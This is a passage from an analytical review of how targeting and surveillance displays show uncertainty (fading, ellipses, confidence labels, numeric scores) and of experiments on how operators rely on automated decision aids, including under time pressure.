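In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, by Riveiro, Helldin and colleagues (2014), air-surveillance operators who could see the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to settle on an identity, but they chose "hostile" and "suspect" more often and gave contacts higher priority. The researchers suggest that these operators were assuming the worst. Soldiers with the threat bar also seemed more ready to call distant figures enemies. Designers should therefore not expect a display of doubt to make operators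 hold fire, because doubt about a harmless-looking contact may also lead operators to fear it.

### Labels people see without asking

A designer can keep probabilities from covering the map by hiding them until the operator points at a contact. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* reports a test of this idea on the Tactical Awareness Kit (TAK), a military map application. The contacts came from a simulated battle, which the researchers paused at decision points to check how well users understood the situation.

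Users understood the uncertainty better when labels stayed on the map. The other design made them move the cursor over a dot to read a probability, so they could miss some of the information. The test had few users and compared only two designs. Its result is about users' awareness and doesn't show whether they made better decisions.

This is consistent with the missile-defence game, in which printed numbers added little, because the two tests made different comparisons. The game compared having a number with not having one, often alongside a graphic that already showed the probability, whereas the TAK test compared a visible number with a hidden one. An operator has little reason to point at a symbol that looks certain, so hiding the number works worst when such a symbol is wrong.

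Permanent labels can quickly cover a crowded map. One compromise is to open labels automatically only for contacts that are near a threshold or whose probability has recently changed. The ship at 49% would then have a visible label before it turned red.

Putting reports on the map instead of in a list probably helps more than the choice of label. In *The Impact of Information Displays on Decision Making* (Shevlin, Jackson and colleagues, 2017), about 100 online players worked in pairs to find four missile launchers on a grid of 25 squares. Scouts of varying reliability reported "no target", "possible target" or "target confirmed". Half the players saw these reports as marks on the grid ("0", "?" or "!"), and the other half read them in a list.

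Players with marks on the grid found 2.35 launchers on average, compared with 1.48 for players with the list and 0.64 expected from random guessing. Players with the grid also finished faster, in 162 seconds instead of 258. Shevlin and colleagues report that players with the list were significantly more confident, but the test statistic they give (t = 1.23) is too small to support that. Because the grid made both certain and uncertain reports easier to use, the game shows the value of a map, but not of any particular way to mark uncertainty.

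### From sensor errors to an ellipse

Uncertainty about position is easier to draw than uncertainty about identity because it has a size and a direction. A radar may measure distance and bearing with different accuracy. At 50 kilometres, an error of one degree in the bearing shifts a contact's plotted position sideways by almost 900 metres, however accurate the distance is. The region where the contact might be is therefore usually longer in one direction than the other.

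A covariance matrix records these errors. Suppose a ship lies to the north-east, and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2 kilometres along the line of sight and 0.5 kilometres across it. In kilometres east and north, the matrix is

Σ = [2.125, 1.875; 1.875, 2.125].

The two entries of 2.125 are the variances (squared standard deviations) to the east and to the north. The entries of 1.875 are positive because the two errors are positively correlated, so if the ship is farther east than reported, it is probably farther north too. The eigenvectors of the matrix point north-east and north-west, the directions in which the errors are uncorrelated. The eigenvalues are the variances in those directions, 4 and 0.25 respectively, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5.

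If e is the distance east and north from the reported position, all the equally likely positions satisfy

eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e = k,

which is the equation of an ellipse. Each half-axis is the square root of k times the variance in that direction. For errors that follow a bell curve, an ellipse that contains the ship with probability p has k = −2 ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the ellipse contains the ship | k | Half-axes | Area |
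|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 2.4 × 0.6 km | 4 km² |
| 75% | 2.77 | 3.3 × 0.8 km | 9 km² |
| 95% | 5.99 | 4.9 × 1.2 km | 19 km² |
| 99% | 9.21 | 6.1 × 1.5 km | 29 km² |

All four ellipses describe the same ship and the same measurement. An operator who doesn't know which percentage the designer chose cannot tell a good fix with a large ellipse from a poor fix with a small one. The 2014 standard defines its "area of uncertainty" as the area where the object is most likely to be, without giving a percentage.

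The ellipse should also grow when reports stop. If the ship keeps its course and speed but the estimate of its velocity is uncertain, then after time t

Σ(t) = Σ₀ + t² Σ_v,

where Σ₀ is the original matrix and Σ_v is the covariance matrix of the velocity error. (This assumes that the errors in position and velocity are independent.) Suppose the velocity error has a standard deviation of one metre per second in every direction, or 3.6 kilometres per hour.

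| Age of the last report | Half-axes of the 95% ellipse | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 4.9 × 1.2 km | 19 km² |
| 30 minutes | 6.6 × 4.6 km | 95 km² |
| 60 minutes | 10.1 × 8.9 km | 282 km² |

After an hour, the area is 15 times as large and almost round, because the velocity error has become much larger than the sensor's original error. Real tracking software usually adds an allowance for small changes in speed and course.

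A captain who wants to escape will make larger changes. For that case, the standard has the farthest-on circle, which is centred on the last report and shows how far the contact could have gone in any direction at top speed. If the ship's top speed is 40 kilometres per hour, the circle covers about 5,000 square kilometres after an hour. The circle contains everywhere the ship could be, while the ellipse shows where it probably is if it has not turned. An operator who confuses the two will search an area that is far too large or far too small.

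The standard's own ellipse can also mislead as a report ages. It is centred on the last reported position, and its size depends on the accuracy of the sensor that made the report, so software that follows this wording literally will draw the same ellipse a minute or an hour after the report.

The software can also move the symbol itself to where the ship should be by now, a method called dead reckoning. The standard gives a symbol moved this way the status "present", which has the same solid outline as a confirmed position. An optional dotted line back to the last report can show that the position is calculated. Without that line, the operator sees a solid red diamond where no sensor has detected the ship.

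### What submariners do with an ellipse

Submarine officers have the most experience with such ellipses, because they mostly listen for other vessels instead of sending out sound pulses. A sound gives them a vessel's bearing but not its distance, course or speed, and distance is usually the most uncertain of the three.

Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994) gave experienced submarine officers eight scenarios of varying difficulty, with uncertainty about a target's position either described in words or drawn as an ellipse. The officers estimated the target's distance more accurately with the ellipse, according to Brolese's *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments* (2005).

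In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) tested 15 officers who taught at the U.S. Navy's submarine school. Seven taught tactics or similar skills and counted as experts in the task, while the other eight taught subjects such as navigation. Each officer manoeuvred a simulated submarine in two scenarios and announced when a contact's position was good enough to fire a torpedo. In one scenario, the display showed the range of possible positions, courses and speeds graphically, and in the other, a table listed the most likely ones.

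The officers would have hit the contact 80% of the time with the graphics and 62% with the table. The experts did equally well with both. The other officers had a hit rate of 75% with the graphics, close to the experts' overall rate of 84%, and did much worse with the table. All the officers thought aloud, and 31% of their remarks with the table contained conclusions they could not have read directly from the screen, compared with 27% with the graphics. The researchers take this as a sign of extra mental work.

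The explanation is plausible because someone locating a contact must turn a table into a mental picture, while graphics supply the picture. Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite earlier work on predicting when a ship would reach a pier, in which an animation helped in the hardest conditions but spatial and numerical displays did not. The best format may therefore depend on whether the operator is judging place or time.

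The statistics are less convincing. The paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, but 15 officers with two scenarios each should have produced 30 results, not 37. Even with 37, hit rates of 80% and 62% give a chi-squared value of about 1.5, far below the published 6.5 and below the 3.84 needed for significance. The graphics also contained more information, because they showed grades for all the possible solutions, while the table listed only a few. The result fits the 1994 finding, but it is weak evidence of how much graphics help.

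To test which ellipse works best, Brolese had 24 students track an enemy submarine and decide when to fire, using a 50%, 75%, 95% or 99% ellipse, only a dot for the target, or only a table. At each stage the students also estimated the shortest and longest distance at which the enemy might be. The six displays produced similar results on most measures. They differed more in how often the students' limits contained the true distance, considered together with how far apart the limits were. On this measure the 99% ellipse did best and the 95% ellipse came second.

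The students may have read their limits off the ends of the ellipse. If the ellipse's long axis lies along the line of sight, the true distance falls between the ends of a 50% ellipse about 76% of the time, and between those of a 95% ellipse almost 99% of the time. These figures exceed 50% and 95% because they ignore sideways error. Someone who treats the edge as a hard limit will therefore make fewer mistakes with a larger ellipse, which is a good argument for using 95% when the operator needs to know how close an enemy could be.

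Both experiments had only one contact. In a crowded strait, 95% ellipses would overlap long before 50% ones did, and where two overlap, the next report might belong to either vessel. Showing the ellipse only for contacts the operator selects would reduce clutter, but it has the same weakness as hiding a probability until someone points at it.

### Fading, blur, outline, size or text

No experiment has compared all the ways of marking a doubtful contact on the same map. The table combines the evidence above with inferences from how each mark works.

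| Mark | How readily people understand it | Clutter | Visibility of doubtful contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Easily as "less", but less of what is unclear | None added | Poor on a busy map |
| Blur or blending | People can rank the icons by certainty | None added | Poor when symbols are small |
| Dotted outline | They have to learn it | Very little | Good only with strong contrast |
| Size | Easily mistaken for importance or distance | Large symbols hide others | Poor if doubtful means small |
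| Text | Exact, if they read it | The most | Good until labels overlap |

Space on the symbol is also limited. In the Air Force briefing *Visualization of Uncertainty*, Aleva and Schaffner (2005) complained that the standard symbols could show up to ten kinds of information about an object but very little about uncertainty. In their pilot study, people began to lose information when a symbol carried more than four or five kinds. Adding a mark for confidence may therefore mean removing something else, such as the name of the unit's headquarters.

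Software could remove less relevant graphics when the operator is busy. Block (2013), in *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization*, built a simulated surveillance display that dropped the least relevant graphics as workload rose. The 24 volunteers were faster and more accurate with it than with a standard display. The new display both showed uncertainty and removed clutter, so the comparison can't separate their effects. On a weapon display, such software would need a rule never to remove a possible hostile, however unlikely.

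Fading symbols to show uncertainty carries a similar danger. Suppose a symbol's opacity equals the probability that the contact is hostile. If missing an attacker is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act once that probability reaches 10%, but a symbol at 10% opacity is almost invisible. Rare targets are easy to miss even at full opacity, and the best-hidden ones may be drawn faintest.

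Fading only the fill as confidence falls would avoid much of this, because the frame would stay at full strength and the operator would be more likely to notice the contact. The 2014 standard already allows translucent fills. A minimum opacity would also help, although the least likely threats would then all look equally likely. With either measure, designers would still need to test the display by counting how many doubtful contacts people overlook, as Fletcher and colleagues did for outlines.

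### An uncertain contact and an old report

Fading a symbol to show doubt is ambiguous because many people would also use fading to show age. Suppose a new aircraft has a 55% chance of being hostile, and a drone identified a missile launcher with 98% confidence three hours ago. If the map fades the aircraft for doubt and the launcher for age, the two symbols may look the same. But the operator needs to identify the aircraft and to find the launcher, which could be 120 kilometres away if it has been moving at 40 kilometres per hour.

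The vehicle that the drone saw is still 98% likely to be a launcher, despite the time that has passed, but it is now doubtful whether the next vehicle to appear near that spot is the same one. If software lowered the launcher's score to 50% because of its age, it would hide a well-identified threat among poorly identified ones. Passing the 98% on to the next truck in the area would instead overstate how likely that truck is to be a launcher.

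A better display would keep the launcher's symbol red, show how far the launcher could have travelled, and state the age of the report. The standard provides a date-time group for showing when a contact was seen, so one seen at 14:30 Greenwich time on 5 December 2026 could have "051430ZDEC26" beside it. Operators then have to subtract that from the current time, perhaps while their watches show another time zone. "Seen 3 h ago" saves them the calculation and is hard to mistake for a statement about identity.

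Telling people in words that a position is old is not enough on its own, as Bryant and Smith found when they warned volunteers that the dots marking friendly forces on a map were out of date. A circle around each dot that grew until the next report arrived would at least have shown them where those forces might be.

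## Experiments on case-by-case confidence in machine advice

Unlike a map symbol, which only describes a contact, a decision aid recommends an answer or an action, which the operator can accept or reject. The aid's overall reliability cannot show which recommendations to reject, but a confidence score for each recommendation can if the score tends to be lower when the recommendation is wrong.

### Pilots in icing conditions

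In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70%. The other half saw a graph of the aid's confidence in its current advice and in the previous four cases.

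The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Price (2012) reports in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* that the pilots without the graph made twice as many errors on the main task and more often followed advice they should have rejected.

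It is less clear whether reading the graph took attention from other work. The pilots also had to watch for equipment failures, and both groups missed all of them. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph added no burden, but Price objects that the test could not show a difference between the groups because everyone failed it.

### Students choosing between two vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no such benefit. 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others might spot the vehicle. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject the advice and learned the right answer after every mission.

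About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had explained that these words meant 90% and 60%, and the advice was right exactly that often. Separately, every student worked through 100 missions with the software's calculations hidden and 100 with them shown as bar graphs. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

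| Condition | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence label | 88% | 73% | 84% |
| Confidence label | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| Label "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 82% |
| Label "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 88% |
| Calculations hidden | 86% | 72% | 83% |
| Calculations shown | 91% | 73% | 87% |

The confidence labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did use them. They accepted "highly confident" advice more readily and faster, in about 10 seconds instead of 12. This helped when the advice was right but hurt when it was wrong, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same.

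Even perfect use of the labels would have improved accuracy only slightly. Someone with the students' average sensitivity (d′ of about 2) would be right 87% of the time using the single best response bias for all the advice, and 89% of the time using the best bias for each label. The ideal bias towards accepting advice is c = −0.2 for "somewhat confident" and −1.1 for "highly confident", while the students averaged −0.23 and −0.53. They shifted their bias in the right direction but not far enough, like the soldiers who adjusted too little to software that marked enemies more often than friends.

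### Why the two experiments disagree

Tatasciore and colleagues point to what the confidence scores meant in each experiment. In the icing simulator, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice 25% of the time. A pilot choosing between two responses should therefore have followed high-confidence advice and done the opposite of low-confidence advice. Some pilots always rejected low-confidence advice, and they were right more often than if they had followed it.

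Scores of 90% and 60% are both above one half, so a student with no other evidence should have accepted the advice in either case. The label could matter only to students who had worked out their own answer and were unsure whether to prefer it to the software's.

The icing result is therefore a weak guide to targeting software that chooses between two answers. If such software calculated a 25% chance that a vehicle was hostile, it would normally recommend "not hostile" with 75% confidence. Scores below 50% make more sense when there are many classes, or when a separate check shows that a sensor has failed.

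Workload may also have contributed. The students had only one task and enough time to check the advice, whereas in several of the experiments with graded alarms, people benefited from the grades while busy with another task. The students were also quite good without help, choosing correctly about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions, more often than the software did.

### Two advisers with the same average

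Suppose an operator has to identify 100 vehicles by type and gets 70 right alone. Two recognition programs each get 75 right. The first gives every answer a confidence score of 75%. The second gives 60 of its answers a score of 95%, and 57 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 45%, and 18 of those are right. Both programs are perfectly calibrated, but only the second program's scores help to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

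The table shows what happens if the operator believes the scores and follows the program whenever its score is above 70%.

| Scores and operator | What the operator does | Vehicles identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on every answer | Follows all the advice | 75 |
| 95% on 60 answers, 45% on 40 | Follows 60, judges 40 alone | 85 |
| Same answers, but scores inflated to 99% and 80% | Follows all the advice | 75 |
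| 95% and 45%, but the operator also gets only 18 of the 40 doubtful vehicles right | Follows 60, judges 40 alone | 75 |

The gain of ten vehicles depends on three conditions. The scores must vary between cases, or the operator has no reason to treat any two differently. They must be calibrated, or the operator must have learned what they mean, because inflated scores hide the point at which the operator's own judgment becomes better than the program's. The program and the operator must also find different vehicles difficult, as they must when the operator checks boxes by eye. They will not if dust makes the same vehicles hard for both to identify.

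Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the ability of scores to separate right answers from wrong ones "metacognitive sensitivity". They derive a formula for how well a person can do with such an adviser. If the person is right with probability h and the adviser with probability a, then

joint accuracy = h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)] + a[1 − Φ(r)],

with r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/d − d/2.

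Here logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)], and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. The distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers is d, measured in standard deviations after the logit converts scores to log odds. The expression in the first square brackets is the share of cases the person judges alone. The last term is the share of cases in which the person follows correct advice.

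The formula shows that a person can reach higher joint accuracy with a less accurate adviser if its d is high enough, so a buyer who compares advisers on accuracy alone may choose the wrong one. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time can reach 77% with an adviser that is right 75% of the time and has a d of 0.5, but 84% with an adviser that is right 70% of the time and has a d of 2.

This is the best possible result rather than a forecast, because it assumes that people know how accurate they are, know what the scores mean and choose perfectly between their own answer and the machine's. It also assumes that the person's chance of being right is unrelated to the adviser's score, which is not true in the dust example. The advantage disappears for people who can only guess, because they should always follow the advice and so do best with the most accurate adviser. An air defence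 operator who sees only a symbol may be close to guessing, although a low score could still be a reason to wait or to ask for another sensor.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people online, who watched moving dots for three seconds and named the most common colour. Each person had an adviser with a set accuracy and a set ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones through confidence scores. People made better decisions when the scores separated the answers better, and in some cases a less accurate adviser helped more than a more accurate one. The task is very different from identifying a target, but the experiment isolates how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which most tests of confidence displays leave uncontrolled.

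### When the aid is worse than its user

Whether a confidence score helps also depends on how good the classifier is. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories such as bear, boat and truck. People first answered alone, then saw a classifier's advice and gave a final answer. Some saw only the classifier's top choice, while others saw all 16 categories, with higher-scoring ones shaded a darker green.

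| Classifier | Effect of showing scores on the odds of changing one's answer | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | Up 56% | Down 23% |
| About as good as people | Up 41% | No significant change |
| Better than people | Down 30% | Up 14% |

With these changes in odds, someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 70% of the time with the worst classifier and about 77% with the best.

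Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect poor calibration, because the worst classifier also had the least well calibrated scores. They could not separate the effects of accuracy and calibration, which changed together. The display is another possible cause, because it showed the classifier's second and third choices as well as its confidence. People may have switched to labels that the other group never saw.

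This is a reason to retest targeting software's display whenever conditions change, because confidence scores that help operators in open desert could worsen their decisions about camouflaged vehicles.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested misleading scores in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. Each mission had five tracks, some of them decoys, and a tablet showed a score from 0 to 100% for each track. Under the rules, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack.

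Participants followed more recommendations, identified more tracks correctly and reported more trust when all five scores in a mission were accurate than when the first three were misleading. They did not follow misleading scores blindly, but they had help that a real crew may lack. After each decision they received a report of whether the track was a target or a decoy, and they could check the combined score against the readings from each aircraft's sensors.

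Scielzo and Lin also conclude that the first few scores in a mission set people's trust for the rest of it. That is plausible, but the paper's text and its table of missions are inconsistent about which scores were accurate in two of the four missions. Everyone saw scores, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

### Trust, compliance and accuracy

These experiments measure different outcomes, and one can improve while another worsens. In Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the worst classifier's confidence scores followed its advice more often and were right less often, while the reverse was true for the best classifier. A developer who judged the display of scores only by how often users accepted the advice would have reached the wrong conclusion in both cases.

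The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists the measures researchers use and distinguishes ratings of trust from reliance and from appropriate reliance. The most informative measures count how often people give up a wrong answer for the machine's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the machine is wrong. A good confidence display should raise both figures. If it raises one and lowers the other, it may only have made people more or less willing to agree with the machine.

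Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found mainly that kind of change. Their 41 students saw each simulated radar image for one second and then had to say whether it had contained an enemy target. After most images, an aid displayed a calibrated score of 25%, 50% or 75% for the presence of a target, as a number on a coloured bar.

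| Aid's score | Targets reported in 24 clear images | Targets actually present | False alarm rate, clear images | False alarm rate, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.2 | 6 | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 12 | 40% | 58% |
| 75% | 18.4 | 18 | 63% | 81% |

The number of reports followed the scores closely. Judging from the averages, students were right on only about 70% of the clear images with a score of 25% or 75%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always answered "no target" at 25% and "target" at 75%. Their answers fit probability matching, which looks like good calibration of trust but lowered their accuracy here, as it can with alarms.

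Spain and Bliss describe the rise in false alarms as a form of automation bias. Part of the rise was reasonable, since targets were more common at higher scores, but the extra false alarms could be unacceptable if reporting a target meant firing at it.

The aid's reputation also influenced the students' reports, which is harder to defend. The researchers described the same aid to half the students as an advanced "expert" system and to the rest as an obsolete one. When the images were poor and the score was 50%, students with the "expert" aid reported 15.7 targets in 24 images and had a false alarm rate of 68%, compared with 12.8 targets and 58% for the others. Half of those images contained a target, so a score of 50% was no evidence either way. A sales brochure or an impressive name could similarly make a crew more willing to shoot.

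The machine's confidence can also affect people's confidence in themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. This small change is appropriate if the AI's certainty is justified.

Price compared numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, words and facial expressions as ways to show an aid's confidence to people choosing a prescription drug plan. None of them affected trust or performance compared with no display. Price doubts that people used the information, and recommends testing an aid with and without such a display before paying for the display.

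### What reasons and raw evidence add

An operator who sees a score of 60% knows to be careful but not what to check. The bar graphs in the experiment with uncrewed vehicles did show what to check. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing above the bar, and a student who compared the graph with the map could see the mistake.

The graphs were therefore a better guide than the confidence labels to whether a recommendation was right. Every wrong recommendation contained a visible error, as did 10% of the right ones. A student who rejected all advice with a visible error would have been right more than 92% of the time, compared with 89% for a student who used the labels perfectly.

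The students reached only about 87% with the graphs. They accepted more of the right advice but rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice, so they seem to have used the graphs mostly as a reason to agree. They also decided about a second faster and reported less workload and more trust. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which showing more of the software's reasoning made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt students to study the graphs more carefully, but the two kinds of information did not reinforce each other.

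An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy substantially, to 49.8%. The explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done far better by following it. The more confident people were at the start, the less likely they were to accept an answer that contradicted their own. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, but the result is a useful warning.

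Raw evidence has an advantage over scores and explanations because the operator can interpret it with knowledge the software lacks. A close-up of a vehicle may show a red cross that the classifier has no category for. The individual sensor readings behind a combined score may show that the radar data matched a launcher while the camera image matched a truck. However, checking the evidence takes longer than reading a score, and a gunner may not have time.

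Conformal prediction produces a prediction set, a short list of labels such as "tank or truck", and the operator must choose between them. Suppose that on hard images the software's top label is right 60% of the time, while a set of two labels contains the right one 90% of the time. An operator who can tell the two apart 80% of the time will be right on 72% of the images (0.9 × 0.8), compared with 60% for accepting the top label. An operator who can tell them apart only 60% of the time will be right on 54%, and would do better to accept the top label. Whether to show the set therefore depends on how well operators can distinguish the pairs of vehicles that the software confuses. Designers can measure this with the images they use to test the software.

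## Reading a probability when time is short

An operator needs time to choose between "tank" and "truck" and to decide how far to trust a score of 60%. The students who chose between two uncrewed vehicles had up to 25 seconds per decision, while the soldiers who judged camouflaged figures under a threat bar or a row of dots took about three seconds each. In three seconds an operator has to find the score, understand it and weigh it against the image.

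### Words that stand for different numbers

Words are quick to read, but people disagree about what probability they express. Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA's national estimates, recalled in 1964 that a 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%, but the colleagues who had approved the phrase had understood it to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

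US intelligence agencies now tie words for probability to numeric ranges. "Likely" and "probable" both mean 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts use the ranges to choose a word, but a gunner who has never seen them will still interpret it in their own way. People agreed much more closely on what phrases meant in the experiment by Bisantz and colleagues, so the amount of disagreement may depend on how well readers know the scale. A display that uses words should probably use few of them, and crews should learn the range for each one.

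### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage removes the ambiguity of words, but people may still not act on it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge 15 photographs. They answered alone, saw the advice of a classifier that was right on 12 of the 15, and then gave a final answer. They received no feedback, and each person saw the classifier's confidence in one of four formats.

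| Format | Did people switch more often when the classifier was more confident? | Right answers given up for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No score | No | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 |

People's switching varied with the classifier's confidence only when that confidence was shown as a frequency. Neither frequencies nor percentages protected people from wrong advice. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which frequencies similarly helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions.

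The frequency format was also odd. For a calibrated score of 72%, people read that the classifier would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The second number is roughly the score multiplied by itself, so a score of 90% would give about 81 and a score of 60% about 36, which widens a 30-point difference to 45. People may have responded to this wider spread rather than to the frequencies themselves. A plainer version would be "of 100 images with this score, 72 are benign".

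The frequencies did reduce false reassurance. When the classifier agreed with a person's wrong answer, people shown no score became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and people shown the raw percentage became 10 points more confident. People shown the frequency became slightly less confident. In targeting, a crew that has mistaken a truck for a launcher may treat the software's agreement as proof.

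People who rated themselves more familiar with probability and statistics were more willing to switch to the classifier's answer. Each step up the five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by about 2.3. This is weak evidence about numeracy, because nobody tested it and people can switch more often without reading the scores any better. People also could not tell which format served them best, since their ratings of how well they understood the scores did not differ significantly between formats.

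Showing people a number can also make them rely on a system more than the number justifies. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied on an AI more when they were told its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a yes-or-no question.

### Pictures taken for the thing itself

Graphics can show probability without requiring arithmetic, but viewers may not realize that they are looking at uncertainty. The psychologists Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn showed people a bracket for the range in which a day's high temperature would probably fall. Some read its ends as the day's high and low, even though a key explained the bracket. People can make the same mistake with the widening cone on a hurricane map. An operator could read an ellipse showing where a ship might be as the area occupied by a group of ships, or a half-full threat bar as a moderate threat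 when it means an even chance of a serious one.

Animated samples can also mislead an operator who only has time for a glance. Suppose a display flashes "enemy" or "friend" ten times a second, and "enemy" appears in 75% of the frames. An operator who looks for half a second sees five frames. If the frames are independent, there is about a 10% chance that most of them show "friend". A static row of dots avoids this problem because it looks the same in every glance.

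Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend numbers and icons where uncertainty is low and graphs where it is high. They add that people who must respond quickly have to recognise a pattern even faster. Targeting often combines high uncertainty with little time, so following both pieces of advice requires a graph that operators can read at a glance. The recommendations come from published research and designers' feedback, and the researchers did not time anyone reading a display.

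### What "87.3%" claims

False precision means showing a value in finer steps than the evidence supports. Suppose a system with a calibration error of ten percentage points shows "87.3%". It could easily be correct in 77% or 97% of such cases, and the display's steps of 0.1 points are a hundredth the size of that error.

Justifying each digit also takes a prohibitive amount of testing. To estimate a rate near 87% to within ten points, with 95% confidence, testers need about 40 labelled images with similar scores. They need about 4,300 to estimate it to within one point, and about 430,000 to within a tenth of a point. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the classifier's raw scores were off by 11 points on average and by 30 in the worst band, but these figures come from a test on only 50 images.

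The table compares how rounding, a range and a coarse grade deal with the problem, using an example in which the rules require a 90% chance before the operator acts.

| Display | What it suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "87.3%" | Not quite enough | The actual rate could be well above or below 90% |
| "About 90%" | Just enough | 84.9% would appear as "about 80%" and 85.1% as "about 90%" |
| "77–97%" | The score cannot settle the question | Probably the slowest to read, and its ends look like firm limits |
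| "High" (75% or more) | Nothing definite about 90% | The operator has to know where the grade begins |

The range represents the uncertainty most accurately of these and would suit an image analyst. A grade is more practical for someone with three seconds, provided its boundary allows for the error. If scores near the top may be ten points too high, a grade that means at least 90% would have to start at a score of 100%. In practice, no score from this system could justify the action by itself, and an operator could not tell that from seeing "87.3%".

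Small differences in a displayed percentage may not affect behaviour much. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the raw and calibrated percentages differed by eight points on average, and people responded to both in much the same way. But the experiment had only about a dozen people per format, so it could have missed a modest effect.

### What hurried people do with advice

People facing a deadline might defer to the machine to save time, or they might keep their own first impression because they have no time to reconsider it. They might also take in only the crudest part of the display, such as its colour or label, without reading the score.

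Many researchers expect people to defer more to a machine when time is short. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats this link as firm enough to validate a new measure of reliance, which should be higher for programmers given one hour than for those given four. However, experiments do not all support the link.

The evidence closest to targeting comes from a simulated drone task in which people looked for targets with an automated aid (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*). Hurried people depended more on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people did as well as the aid alone or better.

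In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles about choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. Some of the 316 people in the main experiment saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could run over. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

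Two other experiments used much shorter limits. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and judged again. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI advice. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

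| Experiment | Time | Performance with advice | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown first | No timer → 60 s | Score 77% → 74% | Flawed advice followed: 41% → 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice after a first answer | No timer → 60 s | Score 79% → 76% | Flawed advice followed: 36% → 44% |
| Hua and colleagues | 10 s → 2 s | Correct 80% → 78% | Answers changed: 15% → 18% |
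| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit → 10 s | Average error 11.7 → 12.2 points | Shift towards advice (0 to 1): 0.48 → 0.54 |

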